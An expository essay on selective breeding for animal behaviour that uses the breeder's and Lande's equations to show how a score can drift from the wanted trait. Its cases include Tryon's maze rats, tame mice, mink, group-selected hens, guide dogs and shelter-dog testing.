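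The institute tried the experiment on wild river otters. It caught 50 over several years, but only eight, all weakly defensive, contributed to the next generation. Lord and colleagues report that few of the otters bred successfully in captivity and that the institute gave up the experiment. Grey rats were nearly as hard to breed at first, and only 14% of the wild-caught animals produced young that lived to adulthood. But the line survived, and its behaviour changed markedly within 13 generations. *The domestication of the larynx* counts the rats as a successful repeat of the fox experiment with wild animals. Lord and colleagues note that the rats came from a population that already lived close to people.

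A breeder can choose only among animals that will breed in captivity, and too few of the otters ever did. Foxes once posed the same problem. In the nineteenth century, most captive foxes in Canada would not mate, and vixens often ate their young, until Dalton and Oulton gave them large enclosures with hollow logs for dens.

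## When the score and the wanted trait come apart

In the fox experiment, friendliness and good scores went together closely enough. This was partly luck, because there is usually more than one way to score well. A rat that gets through a maze quickly may be clever or just hungrier than the others. How much the wanted quality changes with the score depends on how many genetic causes the two share.

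### Selection on several traits at once

The breeder's equation deals with one trait. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended it to several:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β, the selection gradient, lists how strongly the breeder selects on each trait for its own sake. A trait's entry in β is zero if the chosen parents excel in it only because it tends to accompany a trait the breeder scores. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* describes G as a square table in which each diagonal entry is the genetic variance of one trait and each off-diagonal entry is the genetic covariance of two traits, which measures how far the genes that raise one also raise the other. With a single trait, G is the additive genetic variance and β is S divided by the total variance, so their product is h²S, as before.

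Suppose there are two traits, each measured in units of its own standard deviation, so that the diagonal entries are heritabilities. Let the rows of G be (0.35, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.40), and let the breeder select on the first trait only, so that β = (1, 0). Then

change in trait 1 = 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.35

change in trait 2 = 0.20 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.20

The second trait moves by 0.20 standard deviations a generation, even though the breeder never scored it and may not know it exists. Geneticists call this a correlated response. The dispute over the founders leaves it unclear whether the foxes' white patches are an example. Developers have seen loosely similar side effects after training language models on narrow tasks. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer, describes the general effect geometrically, with G both scaling the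 response and deflecting it from the direction of selection.

Suppose the breeder wanted the second trait but scored the first because it was easier to measure. Selecting directly on the second trait, with β = (0, 1), would raise it by 0.40 per generation. Selecting on the first raises it by half as much, which a patient breeder may accept. But if the covariance were −0.20 instead of 0.20, the wanted trait would fall by 0.20 in every generation while the score rose by 0.35, and a breeder who looked only at the scores would think the programme was working.

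A breeder who knows about the second trait can keep it from changing by selecting against it half as strongly as for the first. With β = (1, −0.5), the second trait changes by 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, and the first changes by 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. This is nearly 30% less progress than selecting for the first trait alone, and the breeder also needs a score for the second trait.

Watanabe (2023) notes in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* that the equation holds only under certain simplifying conditions. Selection also changes G over time, and breeders seldom know its entries in advance. In practice, they learn what else changed with the score by breeding a line and then testing it on other measures.

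### Tryon's rats

Innis's *Tolman and Tryon* (1992) credits Edward Tolman, a Berkeley psychologist, with the first published study of breeding rats for maze learning. His score was a rough combination of errors, running time and perfect runs. Wahlsten (1972) reports that Tolman's two lines differed significantly in both generations he bred. But a rat's results on one occasion barely predicted its results on another, and Tolman gave up.

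His student Robert Tryon began again in 1927 with a better maze, which had 17 blind alleys. A rat's score was the total number of times it entered one of them over 19 trials (Hall, 1951). Tryon started with 142 rats of mixed stock and ran each once a day in the maze, which recorded the runs automatically (Hamilton, 1935). He mated the rats that made the fewest errors with each other, and did the same with those that made the most. After seven generations the two lines hardly overlapped, according to the online bibliography *Tryon's Rat Experiment*. They became known as "maze-bright" and "maze-dull".

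Those names suggest that Tryon had bred for intelligence, but in a follow-up study he considered whether the bright rats might simply have inherited a better sense of smell (Tryon, 1939). If so, he reasoned, disrupting the smells and other cues in the maze should remove their advantage. He concluded that keener senses did not explain it.

Searle (1949), in *The organization of hereditary maze-brightness and maze-dullness*, compared the two lines on a much wider range of tasks and found that they differed in motivation and fear rather than in general ability. The bright rats were keener on food, the reward in Tryon's maze, but less keen to escape water. The dull rats were more afraid of mechanical apparatus. On this account, Tryon had bred one line that suited his maze and another that did not, and much of the difference between them had little to do with learning.

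A later experiment by Tolman gives this some independent support. He offered rats from both lines a short cut, and *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reports that about as many dull rats took it as bright ones. The same review notes that a rat could solve Tryon's maze by memorising a sequence of turns or following the scent of earlier rats, so success there didn't require a mental map. But it also reports that the short-cut experiment has replicated poorly, which makes the similar numbers weak evidence. Searle's comparison is stronger evidence because it used many tasks.

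Scores can also be biased when the scorer knows which animals are expected to do well. Gizmodo, a technology news site, describes a 1963 study in which psychology students trained rats they believed were maze-bright or maze-dull. The students found clear differences in learning, then discovered that their rats were ordinary animals assigned at random. Tryon's self-recording maze protected him from much of this bias. It did not solve Searle's problem, because even an accurate count of errors may not measure the trait the breeder wants.

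### Mice that tolerate a hand and mice that seek one

The zoologist Edward Price defined tameness as the extent to which an animal is reluctant to avoid people or motivated to approach them. *A way of making tamed animals from wild mice* (2013), from the National Institute of Genetics in Mishima, Japan, starts from this definition. The two traits it combines might have different causes. Researchers at the institute call reluctance to avoid people passive tameness and motivation to approach them active tameness. In *Selection for reluctance to avoid humans during the domestication of mice*, Goto, Tanave and colleagues (2013) devised tests to measure the two separately.

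To measure active tameness, an experimenter rests a hand in a box 40 centimetres square, moves the fingers slightly, and records how long the mouse spends touching the hand in one minute. To measure passive tameness, the experimenter slowly follows the mouse with a hand until the hand touches it, then records how long the mouse tolerates being touched. In another test, the experimenter puts the mouse on one hand, strokes its back, and times how long it stays, up to ten seconds.

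Goto and colleagues compared seven laboratory strains of mice with ten strains derived more recently from wild mice. The laboratory mice tolerated touch much better but were no more inclined to seek it. Nobody had used these tests to choose which mice to breed, but people had kept and handled the laboratory mice's ancestors for generations. Those people needed mice that tolerated handling, because a mouse that sits still is easier to keep than one that leaps out of the cage, but they had no particular use for affection.

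In *Selective breeding and selection mapping using a novel wild-derived heterogeneous stock* (2017), Matsumoto, Goto and colleagues then bred mice for contact-seeking itself. They crossed eight wild strains from different countries to get a varied starting population, kept 16 breeding pairs in each group, and tested up to 160 mice per group in every generation. From each set of five mice, they bred the one that touched the hand longest. By the twelfth generation, mice in the two selected lines touched the hand for an average of 3.4 and 7.2 seconds in the minute, compared with about one second in each of the two control lines. Some of the gap arose because the control mice sought less contact over the generations.

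*Combined change of behavioral traits for domestication and gene‐networks in mice* (Matsumoto, Nagayama and colleagues, 2021) followed the lines to the sixteenth generation. Both lines selected for seeking contact became more tolerant of touch and stayed longer on a hand, although nobody had chosen parents for either trait. The selected mice also jumped less when the hand pursued them, a behavior typical of wild mice. *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut* reports that the differences were still there in the twenty-seventh generation.

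Selection for seeking contact also increased tolerance, but whatever selection produced laboratory mice increased only tolerance. This is puzzling under Lande's equation because G, the matrix of genetic covariances, is symmetric. If selecting for contact-seeking raises tolerance, selecting for tolerance should raise contact-seeking just as strongly. G may differ between the two populations, since it is specific to a population, as heritability is. The laboratory strains came from one European subspecies, while the selected lines descended from three. Alternatively, the early keepers may have selected on something other than tolerance as the test measures it. Or a comparison of seven strains with ten might have been too small to detect a modest difference in contact-seeking. The published comparisons do not show which explanation is right.

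The two selected lines also differed genetically, even though the breeders scored them the same way. In the better line, a stretch of chromosome 11 from one of the eight founding strains had reached a frequency of about 75%. The other line had lost it by chance early on but still improved. Selecting on the same score therefore produced similar behaviour through partly different genetic changes. Two such lines could react differently to something the test never included, and a breeder could not tell this from their scores.

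Some of the selected mice's tameness may come from their gut bacteria rather than their own genes. *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut* found that this bacterium was more common in both selected lines than in their controls. The researchers put one strain of it into the drinking water of unselected mice for three weeks, and those mice then spent longer touching the hand than mice given a plain salt solution. Each group had only 12 mice. The treated mice did not become noticeably more tolerant of being touched, which suggests that one kind of tameness can change without the other, even though breeding had changed both together. The researchers attribute the difference in bacteria between the lines to selection, but the lines lived in separate racks, so some of it may have arisen by accident.

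Venkatachalam, Biswa and colleagues (2024), in *Association of tameness and sociability but no sign of domestication syndrome*, found that the contact-seeking mice were also more sociable with other mice, but did not have the patchy coats and other physical changes that people associate with domestic animals. *Selective breeding makes mice playful towards humans and other mice*, from the National Institute of Genetics, reports that they also play more, both with human hands and with one another, and make ultrasonic calls when tickled. The breeders appear to have instilled a broad sociability that includes a liking for hands.

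### Mink and the stick

Danish researchers bred mink using an even simpler test. While the mink is out of its nest box, someone pushes a tongue spatula through the front of the cage and watches how the animal reacts. *SNP markers associated with body size and pelt length in American mink* describes the procedure and credits it to Malmkvist and Hansen. *Benefits of a Ball and Chain*, a study of cage enrichments, gives the usual categories. A fearful mink retreats or stays at the back, a curious one approaches and makes contact, an aggressive one bites hard and keeps biting, and an unresponsive one does none of these within 30 seconds.

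The aggressive category matters, even though few farmed mink fall into it, because an attacking mink also comes forward and touches the stick. If breeders had scored only how quickly a mink made contact, they would have treated attackers and explorers alike, and might have bred a line with plenty of both. To tell them apart, the tester only has to watch what the mink does when it reaches the stick. The test is also quick enough to use on a large scale, and *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* cites a heritability study that used it on more than 26,000 animals.

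A mink that explores a stick may be at ease with sticks, with people, or with new things generally. In *Generalization of fear in farm mink*, Malmkvist and Hansen (2002) compared lines that differed in how confidently they reacted to people, and found that the difference extended at least partly beyond reactions to people. The *Welfare of American mink* review reports that confident mink were also quicker to approach a strange mink.

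The mink's greater readiness to approach other mink points to lower fear in general rather than any special attachment to humans. That suits someone who wanted a less fearful animal, but may not suit someone who wanted a mink that likes people. Low fear could also be a drawback where caution is useful, for instance if an unfamiliar mink is hostile.

Work on ordinary farmed mink suggests that this kind of fear is partly a single trait. *Context Matters* tested mink in their home cages with two unfamiliar objects, one of which made a noise, a mirror, and an unfamiliar mink in the next cage. Measures of shyness were consistent across these tests, although the study concludes that different tests reveal different aspects of shyness and boldness. None of the four tests involved catching and holding the animal, as farm workers must. The *Welfare of American mink* review suggests breeding for less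 fearful and less aggressive responses as one possible way to reduce handling stress, and recommends further research on whether a combination of such measures would reduce it substantially.

### Hens chosen by the cage

In the examples so far, the score was correlated with the wanted trait to some degree. With laying hens, selecting on the obvious score, the number of eggs each hen lays, can reduce the total number of eggs. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which uses poultry breeding as a lesson for how universities judge researchers, explains that the most productive hens in a coop tend to be the most aggressive, and that they peck and sometimes kill the others.

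Poultry geneticists describe this by splitting a hen's genetic merit into two parts. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* calls the effect of her genes on her own performance the direct effect, and their effect on another bird the associative effect. In a cage of n hens, her total contribution is

direct effect + (n − 1) × associative effect

Suppose, using invented figures, that a heritable habit of bullying makes a hen lay 10 more eggs and each of her cage-mates lay 2 fewer. In a cage of nine, her bullying changes the total by 10 − 8 × 2 = −6 eggs. A breeder who compares individual hens sees her 10 extra eggs and breeds from her, so the next generation contains more bullies. If the breeder compares cage totals instead, the breeder sees the loss of 6 and rejects the whole cage.

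William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried the second method in an experiment summarised in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. He housed the daughters of each sire together in nine-bird cages, and kept or rejected each family based on the group's survival and the number of eggs it laid. Mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens caged alone. Most of these deaths had come from pecking, but nobody scored aggression or worked out which hen had attacked which.

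The fall happened in only four generations, so differences in feed or disease between years could have contributed. A hen living alone cannot die from a cage-mate's pecking, so the similar death rate in solitary and crowded cages suggests that cage-mates were by then causing few of the deaths. An unselected line in nine-bird cages, bred alongside the selected one, would have shown more directly how much of the improvement came from selection.

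Housing sisters together strengthens selection between cages. If Muir had filled his cages at random, most would have held a few vicious hens and a few gentle ones, so the cages would have differed less. Sisters tend to share whatever genes affect pecking, so rejecting a cage removes many copies of those genes at once. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* gives the conditions under which selection between groups works best: small groups of close relatives, little movement between them, and no survivors from failed groups. Most biologists doubt that these conditions often occur together in nature, but a breeder can arrange them.

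Selecting whole groups works better when their members are related, but it can work when they are not. *The prospects of selection* describes experiments in which Wade selected flour beetles for larger or smaller populations. Choosing whole groups worked in both directions, even though he had formed the groups at random, but choosing individuals did not. Goodnight found the same contrast for leaf area in the small plant *Arabidopsis*. A plant may have large leaves because it shades its neighbours, and when every plant inherits that tendency, none of them benefits.

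### Did humans domesticate themselves?

Some researchers think something like this happened to people. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, proposes that *Homo sapiens* has undergone unusually strong selection against reactive aggression for the last 300,000 years. *Honor in the Wild* describes his distinction between reactive aggression, an emotional response to a perceived threat, and proactive aggression, a deliberate attack in pursuit of a goal. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham argues that groups got rid of violent bullies by planning together to kill them. If so, selection worked against men who lost their tempers but not against the men who plotted to kill them, so people could have become calm in daily life without losing the capacity for planned violence.

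The hypothesis is contested, and the evidence for its central mechanism is indirect. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham's admission that nobody can work out how often such executions took place. *Human Social Evolution* rejects the comparison with domestic animals altogether and argues that humans evolved finer control over their emotions, which lets them hold back aggression or call it up as the situation and local norms require. That theory also predicts that people will seldom lash out but can still plan an attack, so the pattern does not favour Wrangham's account over this one. Wrangham also relies partly on anatomical similarities between humans and domestic animals, which are weaker evidence if tameness does not cause the similarities among the animals.

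### When the instilled trait matched the wanted one

Of these cases, Muir's hens show the closest match between the score and the wanted trait. He wanted hens that would live and lay in crowded cages, so he put them in crowded cages and counted the survivors and the eggs. Hens could hardly score well without doing what he wanted. If he had wanted gentle hens, the same counts would have been weaker evidence, because a cage of timid birds might have survived just as well.

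The trait Tryon wanted in his rats was broader than his test. Learning ability should appear in many tasks, but he used one maze with one kind of reward, so a trait useful only there could contribute as much to the score as a trait useful everywhere. More varied tests would have helped. Suppose that general ability and appetite for the reward each contribute 0.2 to the genetic variance of the score, independently of each other. Half of the response to selection is then in ability. If the breeder instead averages the scores from four tasks, each affected by its own unrelated trait that contributes 0.2, the variance from ability stays at 0.2 and the variance from the task-specific traits falls to 0.05. Ability's share of the response rises to 0.2 / 0.25, or 80%. Averaging would not reduce the contribution of a trait that helps equally in all four tasks, as a love of food might if food were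 always the reward.

It also matters whether rival traits can produce the scored behaviour. A mouse with dull senses, or one that freezes when frightened, might do well in a test of tolerating touch, but neither is likely to cross a box to reach a hand. Selecting for active approach excluded these animals, and the resulting line was also tolerant of touch. The mink breeders gained a similar benefit by distinguishing contact from attack. In both species, the lower fear or greater sociability also appeared in encounters with other animals, though breeders had not used those encounters to choose parents. This suggests a shared cause rather than a habit tied to the test.

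A breeder cannot learn any of this from the score alone. Somebody has to test the finished line in a situation that wasn't used for selection, and this may not happen for years. Tryon began breeding in 1927, and Searle published his comparison 22 years later.

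## Dogs: breeding a line compared with testing an individual

Guide-dog schools make this kind of check on every dog they breed. They choose parents partly by how young dogs behave in set tests, then spend months finding out whether the offspring can lead a blind person through traffic. Shelters and pet owners, by contrast, want to know how a single dog, usually one they had no say in breeding, will behave in a new home. Dogs therefore let us compare, within one species, how well people can shift the average behavior of a line and how well they can predict the behavior of an individual.

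Dog breeders start with an advantage because dogs take to people far more readily than hand-raised wolves do. *Being a Dog* reports that these wolves' trust does not easily extend beyond particular caregivers.

### How a guide-dog school breeds for behaviour

In the early 1980s, the Seeing Eye, a school in New Jersey, became the first guide-dog organisation to choose parents by estimated breeding value, according to *Breeding values and index creation for health and behavior traits* (Thorsrud, Evans and colleagues, 2025). An estimated breeding value is a prediction of what an animal will pass on to its offspring. A computer program calculates it from the animal's own scores and those of all its recorded relatives, giving more weight to close relatives. Pooling the scores of dozens of relatives averages out much of the luck in any one score.

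The method worked well on hips. In eight generations, the share of The Seeing Eye's dogs with an excellent hip score rose from 43% to 94% among Labradors and from 34% to 93% among German shepherds (Chen, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, *Advancing Genetic Selection and Behavioral Genomics of Working Dogs Through Collaborative Science*). A vet can score a hip from an X-ray, but behaviour is much harder to score.

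Guiding Eyes for the Blind, a New York school that weans about 520 puppies a year, most of them Labradors, decided in 1995 to move to estimated breeding values, but took nearly two decades to use them for behaviour. Nearly twice as many of its dogs failed for behaviour as for health, but the school had no useful way to score behaviour. It tried a questionnaire called C-BARQ and found the scores barely heritable in its own dogs. They may be more heritable in other dogs. *A Solution for the Shortage of Detection Dogs* (Leighton, Hare and colleagues, 2018) cites a heritability of 0.46 for the questionnaire's trainability score in Labradors. Working-dog breeders from several countries then spent ten years developing the Behavior Checklist, which trained observers use to rate a dog's reaction to things like loud noises, strange floors and a harness handle lying on its back. In 2014, Guiding Eyes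 had enough of these ratings to start selecting on them.

Each dog now has a breeding value for every trait on the school's list, and the school combines them into a single index:

index = sum over traits of (emphasis ÷ genetic standard deviation) × estimated breeding value

The division stops a trait from dominating just because dogs' scores on it vary widely. In the first index, each health trait's emphasis was proportional to the share of rejections it had caused. By 2021, about half the weight was on behaviour. The school recalculates the index every two weeks and picks nine females and three males a month for closer examination. Before the school adds a new behavioural trait, someone who knows the colony checks that the breeding values rank the dogs roughly as expected.

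Guiding Eyes used to breed 4.8 puppies for each one that became a guide dog and now breeds 3.6, so its success rate rose from about 21% of puppies born to about 28%. The school has used the same assessment criteria since 2000, so the years are comparable, but Chen and colleagues describe no unselected line for comparison, so some or all of the rise could come from better rearing or training. Rearing clearly matters. When a parvovirus outbreak in 2017 shut down the programme that introduced young puppies to new sounds and objects, the number of dogs with a moderate or severe fear of noise rose sharply.

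Success rates elsewhere vary widely. Leighton and colleagues cite figures of 30% for South African police dogs and for customs dogs in Tokyo, 30 to 50% for several guide and assistance programmes, and 50 to 56% for Australian guide dogs. An international survey of guide-dog schools found training completion rates from 23 to 100%, which suggests that the schools don't all start counting at the same point. *Investigation of the Behavioral Characteristics of Dogs* reports that one programme, which breeds dogs to detect explosives carried by people, placed 63% in that role and another 17% in other explosives work. These figures exclude dogs released for medical reasons, of which there were only eleven.

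According to *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs*, organisations that breed their own dogs report their highest success rates with those dogs. The advantage may not be entirely genetic, since a school that breeds a puppy also controls its first weeks. A well-behaved dog can still fail, because guide work requires ignoring food, scents and other dogs, and disobeying a command when obeying would be dangerous. Many dogs that fail go on to other work or to pet homes.

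### How heritable the behaviour is

Published heritability estimates differ, even for similar dogs. Michael Goddard and Rolf Beilharz, whose work on guide dogs in the 1980s began much of this research, found heritabilities from 0 to 0.58, depending on the trait. For Guiding Eyes' dogs, Chen and colleagues give 0.32 to 0.56 for behavioural traits and 0.46 for success in the programme. In *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers* (2026), Riser, Russenberger and colleagues found only 0.08 to 0.21 for 17 traits from the Behavior Checklist. At The Seeing Eye, Thorsrud and colleagues found no behavioural trait with a heritability above 0.21, and estimated the heritability of success at 0.04.

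Small samples explain some of the disagreement. *Genetic dissection of behavioral traits related to successful training* estimates the heritability of qualifying as a drug-detection dog at 0.84 in German shepherds and 0.17 in Labradors, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.3, so the two breeds may not differ.

That can't be the main reason for the gap between Chen's figures and Riser's, because both used large numbers of dogs from Guiding Eyes. Riser's group compared each dog with others that the same organisation had scored in the same month. This removes differences between testers and seasons. Littermates share these conditions, so their effects can look like those of shared genes. The group also suggests that years of selection may have reduced the genetic variation. But breeders had used breeding values to select on only a handful of the 17 traits, so this can explain only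 part of the low range.

The lower figures are safer to reason from, and even they allow breeders to make substantial changes. With a heritability of 0.15 and selection as strict as in the fox experiment, the breeder's equation predicts a gain of 0.15 × 1.73, or 0.26 standard deviations, per generation, which is about half a standard deviation in two generations.

The same heritability means that genes predict one dog's behaviour only weakly. Riser and colleagues estimate that their DNA-based breeding values correlate at about 0.50 with dogs' true breeding values. At a heritability of 0.15, true breeding values correlate at √0.15, or 0.39, with dogs' behaviour scores. So the DNA-based values should correlate with those scores at roughly 0.50 × 0.39, or 0.19.

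Thorsrud's group tested such predictions directly on 844 Labradors. Among traits scored in ordered grades, the predictions correlated best, at 0.25, with how firmly a handler has to control a distracted dog. For predictions of success, the group measured the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful dog above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The model scored 0.57 using DNA alone and 0.72 when the researchers added trainers' ratings of the dog's own behaviour.

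Watching a dog therefore told the researchers more than reading its DNA. But 0.72 overstates how well the ratings forecast success, because the researchers weighted each rating by how well it tracked success in these same dogs. The trainability rating, which got the most weight, also came late. The trainer gave it either as the dog approached its first class with a blind handler or when the school rejected it. On the other hand, the study included only dogs that had lasted six to eight weeks in training, so the model had the harder task of separating dogs that were all fairly promising.

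### Two failures of breeding

In 2010 and 2011, the only behavioural measure in Guiding Eyes' index was whether a dog had completed guide training. Although the programme's purpose is to produce dogs that complete the training, selecting on this measure increased the number of dogs with excessive body sensitivity, meaning that physical contact with objects inhibited them. The school found that the measure favoured dogs that were easy to control, and that many were easy to control because they were oversensitive. The trend reversed after the school started scoring body sensitivity and added it to the index.

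This is the kind of correlated response that Lande's equation describes, and it happened to experienced breeders using a good score. They caught it because they kept records on many traits, and they could change the index in response.

English springer spaniels are a more serious case. Some, particularly from show lines, growl at, snap at or bite members of their own household with little apparent provocation. Owners call this "springer rage", though the name probably covers several conditions, including ordinary defensive aggression and perhaps, in rare cases, something like a seizure. Nobody knows the cause. The problem seems to cluster in certain pedigrees, so a plausible explanation is that popular sires spread an inherited tendency, but nobody has identified a gene responsible. If that explanation is right, breeders spread the tendency unintentionally while selecting for appearance and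 good behaviour in the show ring, and a dog that behaves well there can still bite its owner at home.

Using many sires reduces this risk. Chen and colleagues suggest limiting each male to eight litters and each female to three or four. Guiding Eyes tries to use all its stud dogs equally and prefers to breed from less closely related dogs. Even so, the average inbreeding coefficient (the chance that a dog inherits two copies of the same ancestral gene) rose from 3.4% to 16% over eight generations.

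### How much breed reveals about one dog

*Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (2022), by Kathleen Morrill and colleagues, found that breed explained on average only 9% of the variation in behaviour between individual pet dogs, although most behavioural traits had a heritability above 25%. This is less than one might expect if a few generations of selection can change behaviour, since people have kept breeds apart for more than a century. The study surveyed the owners of 18,385 purebred and mixed dogs and analysed DNA from 2,155 dogs. Jessica Hekman, the study's second author, writes in *Breed, Behavior, and Mutt Genomics* that breed explained nothing for some traits and as much as 25% for others, with the strongest effects on biddability, which was measured by questions broadly about responsiveness to people.

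If breed explains 9% of the variance in a trait whose standard deviation among all dogs is 1, breed averages have a standard deviation of √0.09, or 0.3. Assuming scores follow a bell curve within each breed, a random dog from a breed 0.3 above the overall average will outscore a random dog from a breed 0.3 below it about 67% of the time. If breed explains 25% of the variance, the corresponding breeds are 0.5 above and below the average, and the dog from the higher breed will outscore the other about 79% of the time. Those odds could help someone choosing among hundreds of dogs, but they are poor grounds for trusting one dog.

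Other studies appear to contradict Morrill's group. *Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding, Predation, Temperament* cites an average heritability of 0.51 among breeds for 14 behavioural traits, and 0.68 for aggression towards strangers. The discrepancy is probably partly because, as Hekman notes, earlier studies often used averages for whole breeds. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Suppose breed explains 9% of the variation between dogs, and a researcher averages the scores of 100 dogs from each breed. The variance from individual differences falls a hundredfold, from 91% to 0.91% of the original variance. Breed then accounts for 9 / 9.91, or about 91%, of the variation in the averages.

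Morrill's result also does not show that selection for behaviour is weak. The group explains the result by proposing that the behaviour people associate with modern breeds is mostly thousands of years old, and that breeders in the last two centuries have selected mainly for looks. Selecting for coats and ears would do little to make breeds differ in temperament. Guide-dog breeders, by contrast, have steadily selected their Labradors for behaviour. The survey could not detect any effect of this, because it put Labradors from show, field, pet and assistance lines in one category.

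*Differences in Trait Impulsivity Indicate Diversification of Dog Breeds* separated working lines from show lines in 716 border collies and 445 Labradors. Working and show dogs of the same breed differed in impulsivity more than the two breeds did. This supports paying attention to the line rather than the breed, though all the differences were small. Guiding Eyes' records are better evidence of what selection can do, because they follow one population over many generations.

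Aggression may be harder to select for than biddability. The National Canine Research Council, an advocacy group, points out in *are some dogs grouchier than others* that Morrill's group found no significant link between a dog's genes and how easily frightening or annoying things provoke it. If genes account for little of the difference between dogs in this trait, breeders have little to select on. But the study relied on owners' answers about roughly two thousand pets, and its failure to find a link does not show that there is none. The Novosibirsk institute did breed a line of foxes for aggression.

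### Testing puppies

Hekman concludes that choosing the right breed can improve a buyer's chances of getting a particular trait, but that learning about an individual dog requires assessing it. However, assessments are not very good either.

Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues (2013), in *Personality Consistency in Dogs*, pooled 31 studies that had measured the same dogs at least twice. The average correlation between the earlier and later measurements was 0.43. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a dog in the top half the first time has about a 64% chance of being in the top half the second time. The correlation was higher when less time had passed and when the researchers used exactly the same test. In one of the studies, dogs' confidence in fairly unfamiliar places correlated at 0.52 over two or three days but only 0.16 over one to three months.

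Age also made a difference. *The Predictive Value of Early Behavioural Assessments in Pet Dogs* reports an average correlation of 0.30 for dogs first tested before their first birthday and 0.51 for older dogs, or chances of about 60% and 67% on the same top-half measure. Aggression and submissiveness were the most consistent traits in puppies. Fearfulness, sociability and responsiveness to training were the least consistent, and these are much of what guide-dog schools want to know about a puppy.

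Three studies by Goddard and Beilharz gave average correlations of 0.20 to 0.38, and an earlier study of 239 guide dogs gave 0.14. Fratkin and colleagues cite a better result for puppy tests, from a study in which assessments from as early as eight weeks predicted suitability for police work at 18 to 24 months. They also found that scores were about as consistent from puppyhood to adulthood as between two points in puppyhood, which counts against the common belief that growing up erases what a puppy test measures.

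Giving a dog the same test twice shows whether its reactions are consistent, but not whether they predict how it behaves outside the test, which is what the owner wants to know. Studies of tests given at six to twelve weeks, when many buyers and breeders choose a puppy, have been inconclusive. Leighton and colleagues found the evidence for screening at eight weeks so poor that their plan for a national breeding programme assumes the programme will keep every puppy.

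*Spotlight on Assistance Dogs* reports that, in one study of six-week-old guide-dog puppies, 4 of the 11 responses tested were moderately heritable, including following a person and retrieving, but that these responses did not predict success in training. A breeder could therefore have changed all four by selection without producing more guide dogs.

Schools have good reason to want something better. Riser and colleagues estimate that a programme loses more than $12,000 on each dog it dismisses. According to *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* (2026), many unsuitable dogs still go unrecognised until they are one or two years old.

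### Testing shelter dogs

Animal shelters test dogs mainly to find those that might hurt someone. In a typical test for food guarding, a staff member uses a fake hand on a stick to pull away the dog's bowl and touch its cheek while it eats. In a 2005 survey by the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, 89% of the shelters that responded said they assessed behaviour, and almost all of those checked for guarding around a food bowl. But two later studies found that the test poorly predicted food guarding at home, according to *The Impact of Excluding Food Guarding from a Standardized Behavioral Canine Assessment*.

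*Results of Behavioral Evaluations Predict Length of Stay for Shelter Dogs* summarises the dispute. Supporters of testing say that the results, combined with other information, help shelters match dogs with adopters and keep dangerous dogs out of the community. Critics reply that the tests provoke dogs in artificial ways, and that staff have usually removed the obviously dangerous dogs before testing begins. Serious aggression is rare among the remaining dogs, so it is hard for any test to detect. Gary Patronek and Janis Bradley, the best-known critics, compared shelter tests to flipping a coin in a 2016 paper, and their argument depends largely on this rarity.

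In 2026, *Development and Validation of an Observational Behavior Tool (LIFE™)* still described the tests' record on aggression as poor, although some had predictive value for fear and anxiety. It also mentions a 2007 study by Christensen and colleagues that supports the tests' defenders. Dogs that showed no aggression in a formal test later showed little aggression towards their owners and little guarding at home. This would reassure an adopter, but it is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because when few dogs have a problem, most dogs that pass any test will turn out well, even if the test has no value.

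### An illustration with 1,000 dogs

To compare breeding with testing, suppose that 2% of 1,000 dogs will bite someone seriously during their lives. Suppose also that a test flags 80% of the dogs that will bite (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those that won't (its specificity). *Abilities of Canine Shelter Behavioral Evaluations and Owner Surrender Profiles* used the same kinds of measure, following Patronek and Bradley, to compare shelter results with adopters' reports on 139 dogs.

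The test flags 16 of the 20 future biters and 196 of the 980 other dogs. More than nine in ten of the 212 flagged dogs would therefore never have bitten anyone seriously. The test is still much better than a coin flip, since a flagged dog is about fifteen times as likely to bite as one that passed. But a flagged dog's chance of biting is only 7.5%, far too low for a shelter to know that the dog is dangerous.

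Now suppose the breeder instead lowers the line's average tendency to bite. In a simple threshold model, this tendency follows a bell curve, and a dog bites seriously if its tendency is above a fixed threshold. If 2% of dogs exceed the threshold, the threshold is 2.05 standard deviations above the average. If selection lowers the average by half a standard deviation without changing the spread, the threshold is 2.55 standard deviations above the new average, and about 0.5% of dogs exceed it. The breeder has prevented about 15 of the 20 serious biters without knowing which dogs they would have been.

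| Policy | Dogs placed in homes | Future biters among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Test, and reject flagged dogs | 788 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Breed for a lower average | 1,000 | about 5 | 0.5% |
| Breed, then test and reject | about 797 | about 1 | 0.1% |

Testing and breeding make homes about equally safe here, but testing also turns away 196 harmless dogs. A guide-dog school that expects most of its puppies to fail might accept that. In a shelter, a false alarm can leave a harmless dog waiting longer for a home, or without one. The result also depends on a more accurate test than shelters seem to have. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the shelter would reject 404 dogs, and 1.3% of those it placed would still bite.

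The breeding figure has weaknesses too. It depends on breeders having a heritable score for the tendency to bite. At a heritability of 0.15, the shift takes about two generations of strict selection, but at 0.02 it would take about fourteen. The figure also depends on many small causes adding up to a bell curve. If most serious bites came from a few dogs with one rare inherited condition, as some accounts of the springers suggest, lowering the average of the line might hardly affect the number of these bites.

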